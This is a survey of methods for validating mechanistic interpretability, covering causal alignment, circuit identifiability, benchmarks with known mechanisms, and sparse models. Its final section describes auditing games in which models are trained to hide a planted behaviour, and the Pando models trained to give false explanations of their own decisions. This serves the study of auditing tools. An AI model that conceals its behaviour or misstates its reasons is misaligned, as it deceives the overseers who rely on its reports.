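The competition entries extended DAS with non-linear functions. They raised accuracy on the country of a city from 58% to 70%, but the one entry for the carry did not improve accuracy. Arad and colleagues warn that such a function, like an overly flexible probe, can find almost any variable, even one the model does not contain. On the city task, the simpler of the two extensions did about as well as the one with an MLP, so the gain there did not depend on the MLP's extra flexibility. Arad and colleagues still want further controls before anyone concludes that these methods have found variables the model uses.

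## When rival explanations pass the same tests

Even a perfect score on such a test doesn't rule out other explanations. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to mechanistic explanations. An explanation is identifiable under a set of tests if it passes them and no incompatible explanation can. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

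### Counting the explanations of a small network

To count the rival explanations a network can have, Méloux and colleagues trained one small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs (a and b), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. Several algorithms can build XOR from simpler logic gates. One computes "a or b" and "a and b", then outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", then outputs 1 if either is true. A full explanation has to state which algorithm the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

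The researchers searched in both directions. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each neuron. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for neurons on which interchange interventions always had the predicted effect. They found four kinds of non-uniqueness:

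- Many circuits reproduce the behaviour. In this network, 85 subnetworks computed XOR perfectly.
- A single circuit has many interpretations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.5 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate.
- Several algorithms fit the same network. Both candidates reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.
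- A single algorithm fits in several places. The two candidates had 159 perfect placements between them.

The count of 45,543 includes circuits that differ by a single connection, so the explanations are not all unrelated. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ. But when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

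Nobody can search a language model in this way. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models should show why.

### The subspace patching illusion

Swapping activations along a single direction can give the predicted answer even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

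h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant (0 on every input). Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

The problem comes from a direction that combines the first two units. Their values are (1, 0) on a base input of 1 and (5, 0) on a donor input of 5. Swapping either unit alone leaves the output at 1. Swapping along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 changes the sum of the two values from 1 to 5 and keeps their difference at 1, which gives (3, 2). The second, dormant unit now has a value of 2, which no input produces. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's, so the diagonal direction passes the test as well as the third unit does.

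Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI task. They used DAS to train a direction that should represent which name comes first in each of two parts of GPT-2 small's layer 8. One was the residual stream, which carries this information to the name movers. The other was the MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. In the table, a 100% reduction would remove the model's preference for the right name, and a larger reduction would reverse it.

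| What the experimenter swaps | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

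Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping only one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. The residual stream direction lost much less of its effect in the same test. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP's activation have no effect on its output, so many directions can include such a part, and Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLPs.

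Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which several of them had developed. They objected that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third unit overlaps with directions that don't affect the output. Removing this overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculated that a swap along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they didn't rescale the remainder to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires. With rescaling, the output is 5. The remainder of the diagonal direction also gives 5, so the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network.

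Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from real models. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they regard a direction that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is the better measure, because three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had also tested factual recall, training each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction can only learn to return the donor's answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

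The two teams agree on several points. Wu and colleagues also found the name-position information in the residual stream after layer 8, where their direction reached 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP. They accept that swaps through disconnected directions will be common in MLPs, but they see this as a fact about the geometry of activations and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units turns the diagonal direction into the faithful one. However, they argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix separate components. Neither team's evidence justifies concluding from a successful swap alone that the model normally uses the swapped direction.

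A simple control is to swap the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If a part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must shift the output the opposite way. By this calculation, the rest of the MLP activation in the table contributes about −55 points. The rest of the residual stream contributes about −17 points, so even the direction that both sides accept has an inflated effect.

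Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, intervening on a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A larger effect from a trained direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

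### How flexible the alignment may be

DAS can only match a variable to directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction and under certain assumptions, a map can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The main assumptions are that every layer's activations still distinguish all inputs, and that some activation in each layer can produce any given output. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the entire input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and insert an activation that produces this answer. Because the map does this computation itself, the score is not evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

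The effect also occurs in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for IOI whose single variable records the order of the names. The algorithm reached 100% on Pythia language models with random weights when tested with a flexible non-linear map.

Allowing only linear maps makes the test informative again. In Pythia-410M, linear maps came close to 100% accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Testing on unseen inputs also helps, because the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that training will find one that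 works on those inputs. When the IOI test sentences contained only names absent from training, the non-linear map failed.

Linear maps can also appear to find variables that the model doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis on Pythia-1b, that the model uses "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one. The map used was slightly more flexible than standard DAS, because it rotates the activations and then also applies a linear transformation to two coordinates. It found a direction that seemed to confirm the hypothesis. This direction combined one that separates masculine from feminine subjects with an unrelated one that controls the number of the verb. The verb-number direction can be active in ordinary use, so the altered activation may look natural. The paper also proves that plain rotations can have the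 same problem, though under stricter conditions.

The same map also controlled the carry in Llama-3.1-8B's additions, where standard DAS had been much less successful. The carry hypothesis is plausible, but two tests count against the direction the method found. The method could also use the carry signal to change sums by amounts other than 10, which a carry never does. Removing the two-dimensional subspace containing the direction reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. Other components may have compensated for the loss, so the ablation is not conclusive by itself.

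### Stating what the tests assume

Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "Validation is not identification." A patching effect shows that the intervention changed the output, but the intervention may have done so by activating dormant pathways. Similarly, steering with an SAE latent shows that the latent can affect behaviour, but not that the SAE has found the model's own units. They cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

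Lin and Liu found that five of the ten papers in their first audit used a score such as faithfulness as causal evidence without separately stating assumptions, and three more did so in part. They then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them, and 19 or 26 papers used a score as a substitute, depending on how the disagreements were settled. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so this audit cannot show that the full papers lack such a section.

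The coders also often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.56 for the type of claim, 0.52 for whether the paper tested its assumptions, 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for disclosure. When another coder repeated the last two judgements, agreement with the earlier results was 0.25 for substitution and 0.08 for disclosure. Lin and Liu take the disagreement about disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may be unclear too. The exact counts deserve little weight, although the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on them.

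They propose that a paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, estimate how the results would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an important assumption fails.

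For the IOI circuit, this would have meant asking in 2022 whether patching activates parallel pathways, the concern Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. Disclosure does not rule out any rival explanations, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could become boilerplate, but it helps critics see which assumption to challenge.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this pragmatic view, and Méloux and colleagues consider it a reasonable option. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

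The comparison with mechanics holds only if rival explanations agree on every experiment, as the formulations of mechanics do. Rival explanations of a network may agree only on the tests run so far. For example, a researcher can use the carry direction to change Llama's sums, but would be wrong to predict that Llama fails at addition without it. The pragmatic reply therefore works if the rivals agree on every prediction and intervention that matters for the purpose at hand. Researchers still have to look for disagreements to find out whether they do.

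Some apparent rivals may also be versions of the same explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method compares two models without first working out what either one does. It creates variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks how often two variants of one model have more similar activations than variants of different models do. If p₁ and p₂ are these proportions for the two models, the score is:

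congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the comparison cannot distinguish the models, both proportions are about 0.5 and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, both proportions are 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for this, four based on sorting and two on counting, and created 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

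On IOI, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. However, models in the same family also share training data, which could itself make their activations similar. The method also requires a circuit as input, so a mistake in the circuit can affect the comparison. It can show that two models probably share an explanation, but not which explanation is correct.

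### Separating the rivals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of rival explanations. Predictive methods such as probes often provide too little information to choose between candidates, and restricting which explanations are allowed helps. Causal methods leave rivals when a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, and more targeted interventions help.

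*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose such interventions. It recommends that researchers use each account of what a component does to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later activations will change, and which will stay roughly the same. The proposed framework draws on neuroscience, and the paper does not test whether it leads to better explanations.

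One example concerns mice preparing a movement. Activity in both hemispheres of the brain predicts the movement, and this activity might depend on each hemisphere separately, on redundant copies in both, or on an exchange between them. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, these results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

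For a neural network, the work above suggests the following steps:

1. Write down at least one rival and find an input or intervention on which it makes a different prediction. If a trained alignment may have memorized names, test it on new names. For XOR, all candidates already agree on the four inputs, so only an intervention can separate them.
2. Run the whole procedure on controls where the explanation should fail, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained version of the model, or an absurd hypothesis. The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans linked a dead fish's "brain activity" to emotions in photographs. In a language model with random weights, a simple probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success. A score therefore has to beat the random network as well as chance.
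3. Combine tests with different weaknesses. A swap can succeed through a dormant pathway, while an ablation can miss a mechanism that has a backup. Repeating the swap on similar sentences does not address either problem.
4. Report the rivals that survive, and limit the claim to what they have in common. If two circuits pass every test and both contain head 9.9, the evidence supports a role for that head but not for the connections on which the circuits differ.

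## Testing methods on small models whose mechanism is known

Controls such as random weights reveal a method's false positives, but researchers need a case where they already know the mechanism to test whether the method can find it. They can create such a case by converting a program into weights, training a network to follow a given algorithm, or building artificial activations from features they chose.

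### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change each value separately, as an MLP does, and others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

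One of the example programs sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. For the list 5, 2, 9, an attention layer and the MLP after it count how many numbers are smaller than each entry, which gives 1, 0 and 2. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from zero, and a second attention layer moves each number to its position.

The compiler works out every value that each operation can produce and builds an MLP or attention head for each operation from a library of handmade parts. It then arranges these MLPs and heads in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream.

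Because the true circuit is known, researchers can score a circuit-finding method by AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks the circuit's edges above other edges. They still have to match the true circuit to the type of ablation, as the X-Proportion program showed.

Compiled models look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share dimensions. Tracr's version of the X-Proportion program has a residual stream of only 14 dimensions, 12 of which represent the input. A method that works only when variables are separated this way would do well on compiled models and fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and let the less important ones overlap, but components that did nothing before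 compression still did nothing afterward.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained test models by gradient descent to make them more like ordinary networks. They started from interchange intervention training, in which the experimenter assigns each variable of an algorithm to certain components and trains the network to pass interchange interventions on those components.

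This goal leaves the other components unchecked. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. Component A does so, while component B adds x and component C subtracts it. Swapping A's activation always has the predicted effect, so the network meets the goal. But replacing B's activation on an input of 4 with its activation on an input of 1 changes the answer from 14 to 11, although B is supposed to be irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such changes:

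L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, M(b; v from s))

Here v is a component outside the intended circuit, b and s are two inputs, and y_b is the correct answer for b. The penalty is zero if swapping v never affects the answer.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until swaps inside the circuit always had the predicted effect and swaps outside it never changed the answer. Without a training penalty for changes caused by swaps outside the circuit, several components there still affected the output. With the penalty, they had no effect under mean ablation but some effect under zero ablation. This can happen because a component may contribute the same value on every input, which a swap preserves and zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the effect under zero ablation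 may also mean the circuits are not entirely true.

The weights of these models are distributed much like those of ordinary trained models. A circuit-finding method also behaved more like it does on ordinary models when it was run on these models than when it was run on compiled ones. However, each of these models performs only one small task.

The benchmark revealed differences in performance between methods that earlier comparisons could not. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and discards those with little effect, beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen AUROC score for ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

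Training the test models to perfect accuracy left very small gradients, which may be why EAP, a gradient-based method, failed on them. In MIB's check on a single IOI model with a known circuit, EAP with mean ablation ranked the true edges better than EAP-IG did. Methods may therefore rank differently on different sets of known circuits.

### Planting features in synthetic data

SAEs can be tested without any network, because they need only activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate an artificial activation a from planted features:

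a = b + Σ c_i d_i

Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i and a strength c_i, which is zero when the feature is absent. The term b is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. About 34 features are active at a time. Features vary in how often they occur, some tend to occur together, and many form trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a general one, such as "dog", is also active.

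The benchmark has two main scores for the latents. One pairs latents with features and averages how closely their directions align:

MCC = average of |w_j · d_i| over the pairs

The direction of latent j is w_j, and both directions have length 1, so 1 is a perfect score. The other score treats each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

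If 90% of a latent's activations are correct and it detects 80% of the feature's occurrences, its F1 is 0.85.

Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. Unlike the SAEs, the probes had labels. The SAEs also had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, a shortage that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider realistic because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Every feature in this test is a single direction, so the SAEs' errors here can't be due to features that are not single directions, which people often blame for SAE failures.

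Good reconstruction was poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, reconstructed the activations most accurately but scored badly on the planted features. As the features overlapped more, their reconstructions improved while their latents got worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) found a larger gap on its own synthetic data, where three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real activations, SAEs partly fixed at random values came close to trained ones, scoring 0.87 versus 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing.

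SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as Matryoshka SAEs learning good latents but reconstructing poorly. However, nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the benchmark's settings for both are guesses.

### Modular addition

In an ordinary trained network, researchers have to work out the mechanism themselves. They have studied networks for modular addition especially closely. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number P, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer trained with P = 113 and concluded that it uses trigonometry:

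1. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines them with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up the results for the five frequencies, and chooses the c with the highest total.

The cosine is 1 for the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, because the cosine hardly changes over 1/113 of a turn. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at different frequencies, so adding the cosines across frequencies separates the right answer more clearly.

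*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the original evidence, which had four parts. Three compared individual model components with the algorithm, mainly by observation. The fourth replaced components with the corresponding steps of the algorithm and checked the output.

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They named Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network simply adds the coordinates of the two points:

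(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

On a clock face, adding the points for 2 and 4 gives a point in the direction of 3, halfway between them, and later layers have to double the angle to get 6. The points for 12 and 6 cancel out, leaving no signal. The signal in a network that adds points this way, called a pizza network, should therefore weaken as the two points move apart, while a clock network's should not. Pizza networks appeared when attention was fixed to be uniform, and clock networks appeared when attention was learned.

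Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They grouped neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole, including in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had released. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, whereas a clock should place them on a circle. The signal in the clock network also weakened with distance, a property that had been used to identify pizza networks. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

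*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks more abstractly. In a pizza network with P = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds to one number also responds to numbers about 4 away, since 59/15 ≈ 3.93. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate fits all the groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

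Whether the two networks use the same algorithm thus depends partly on the level of description. A mechanism that researchers inferred from a trained network is a less reliable standard for testing other methods than a compiled program. The accepted account changed within three years even for modular addition, a simple task.

### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

Palumbo and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a logic problem. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with two parts joined by "or", such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. On formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, the model was right 99.76% of the time.

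According to the explanation, the first layer parses the formula and stores each clause at the position of its second variable. The second layer tries assignments by brute force. It has 34 important neurons, each of which activates when certain assignments make the formula true. If any is active, the model classifies the formula as satisfiable.

To test this, they wrote four axioms that every step of an explanation must satisfy on all but a small proportion ε of inputs. The axioms require a function α that translates activations into the terms of the explanation, such as a list of clauses, and a function γ that translates back.

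- **Prefix equivalence:** running the explanation from the start up to step i gives the same intermediate result as the model.
- **Component equivalence:** step i gives the same result as the model when it starts from the model's own previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the model's answer stays the same when the explanation replaces everything up to step i.
- **Component replaceability:** the answer stays the same when the explanation replaces only step i.

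Written out, prefix equivalence is:

P[α_i(model's state after part i) = explanation's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

The single-step and cumulative versions both matter because errors can add up. If three steps each fail on a different 10% of inputs, the whole chain may fail on 30%. The two equivalence axioms compare intermediate states directly, whereas causal scrubbing and interchange interventions usually compare only outputs.

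The table gives upper limits on the error for single steps, in percent. The researchers described the neurons in two ways. The simple description lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Step | Wrong intermediate result | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004 | 4.2 |
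| Evaluate them (decision trees) | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Evaluate them (simple lists) | 30.9 | 0.3 |
| Combine the results with "or" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The simple lists predict the neurons much less accurately but preserve the model's answers slightly better. A test that measured only the answers would therefore rank the less accurate description higher.

Some of this agreement depends on how the researchers translated between the model and the explanation. They treated "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause; otherwise, the parsing error would be 84.9%. This is reasonable because the order has no logical meaning and hardly affects the second layer. More questionably, they counted a neuron as active from 0.5 but set every active neuron to 2 when translating back. Without this boost, the decision trees changed 24.9% of the answers, which suggests that describing neurons only as "on" or "off" leaves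 out something about how strongly they respond.

Under the same axioms, whether Nanda's explanation of modular addition passes depends on when two intermediate states count as equal. The explanation matched the network perfectly on the test data when states counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When Palumbo and colleagues instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error for the trigonometric step was 100%. The explanation predicts how this step affects the answer, but not the intermediate values the network computes.

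### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train language models that are easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

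The researchers isolated a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. They gave every node, such as a neuron or a single channel of an attention head, an on/off switch, and trained the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes as possible. Switching a node off replaced its activation with its average value (mean ablation). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

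One circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections closes a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another classifies it as single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 4 tokens give an average of 0.5, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a flat one, and it did, even with the nodes outside the circuit active. Dense models with similar abilities made the same mistake, which is some evidence that findings from sparse models can apply to dense ones.

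Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it remained difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study dense models, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the team changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

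*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

A sparse model is still trained, so nobody knows its true circuits in advance. In February 2026, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated most of the reduction in circuit size but found serious problems with the method used to isolate circuits. One test used a nonsense task in which the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

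Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the model was switched off. One node separated questions from other sentences when run in the circuit but not in the full model. In another test, the method searched for a circuit that chose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The two people always had different genders in the search examples, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

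These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. The author suspects that mean ablation, which OpenAI used, might have been more faithful. The author's criticism is of the search method rather than sparse training itself. Another researcher, commenting on the work, recommended switching off random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the unwanted nodes instead of all of them at once. This makes it harder for a search to find nodes whose removal happens to produce the right answer.

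### What carries over to large models

A failure on a known mechanism is strong evidence against a method if the test meets the method's assumptions. For example, SAEs assume that features are directions, yet they miss planted features that are directions, and a real model is unlikely to be easier. A failure is weaker evidence if it comes from a peculiarity of the test. The tiny gradients in InterpBench, for instance, may have caused EAP's failure there.

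Testing a method on a small model can also reveal flaws that would be hard to notice in a large one. Researchers trace circuits in language models with cross-layer transcoders, which imitate a model's MLPs using sparse latents that can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoders replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations, which gave the right outputs but hid the intermediate steps. The paper argues that the training objective encourages this. If so, it does the same when transcoders are trained on large models, although the small network can't show how much this distorts the circuits found there.

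Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked more directly whether synthetic results carry over. He compared scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs in language models, with the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data. One score measures how well ablating latents removes a bias from a probe, such as a link between being a doctor and being male. SAEs that recovered the planted features better scored worse on this test when it ablated many latents. This score and a related one also fell during training on activations from Gemma-2-2B when the test ablated 500 latents, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. The synthetic and real results are therefore both evidence against these scores. He could not check the scores that depend on verbal descriptions, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe.

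Success on a small model is harder to interpret because the model may lack whatever makes the problem difficult. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina tried to reduce this problem in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) with a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. At each token, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in an MLP layer can be active. This made the neurons easier to describe than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well, with a score of 0.866 compared with 0.605. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's predictive performance.

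Since each active neuron adds a known direction to the residual stream, the researchers could check whether other methods recover these directions. An ordinary transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input, did better than an SAE trained on the output alone. The average similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match.

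This test favours the transcoder, because it has almost the same mathematical form as the MLP it imitates. The researchers also gave it the correct number of neurons and the correct number active at once. Nobody knows these numbers for an ordinary language model, or whether it has such units. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. A method that recovers the sparse neurons may not separate such mixtures.

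## Testing tools on larger models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can't write the weights of a large language model by hand, but they can train one, called a model organism, to behave in a way they have chosen. They know what the model does, but not which of its parts produce the behaviour. A test on a model organism therefore shows whether a tool helps somebody find the behaviour, but gives only indirect evidence that the tool describes the mechanism correctly.

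### Auditing games and uplift

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a behaviour and to hide it. Auditors who don't know the behaviour try to identify it, some with the tool under test and some without. The measure is uplift, the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it. Subtracting the second rate accounts for what the auditors could have learned just by talking to the model.

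Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each copy follows its own hidden rule, which uses one to four of the facts. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, others learned to explain them falsely, and the rest did not learn to explain them. An agent sees ten of a copy's decisions and has to predict others.

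On the truthful models, an agent that saw only the ten decisions was right 73.0% of the time. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.4%. But an agent without the tool reached 81.8% by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because", so relevance patching did no better than asking the model. On the models with false explanations, asking reduced accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, while relevance patching raised it to 78.7%.

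Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on uplift. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's decision on a new case X. If the agent makes the best possible use of what it has, then:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

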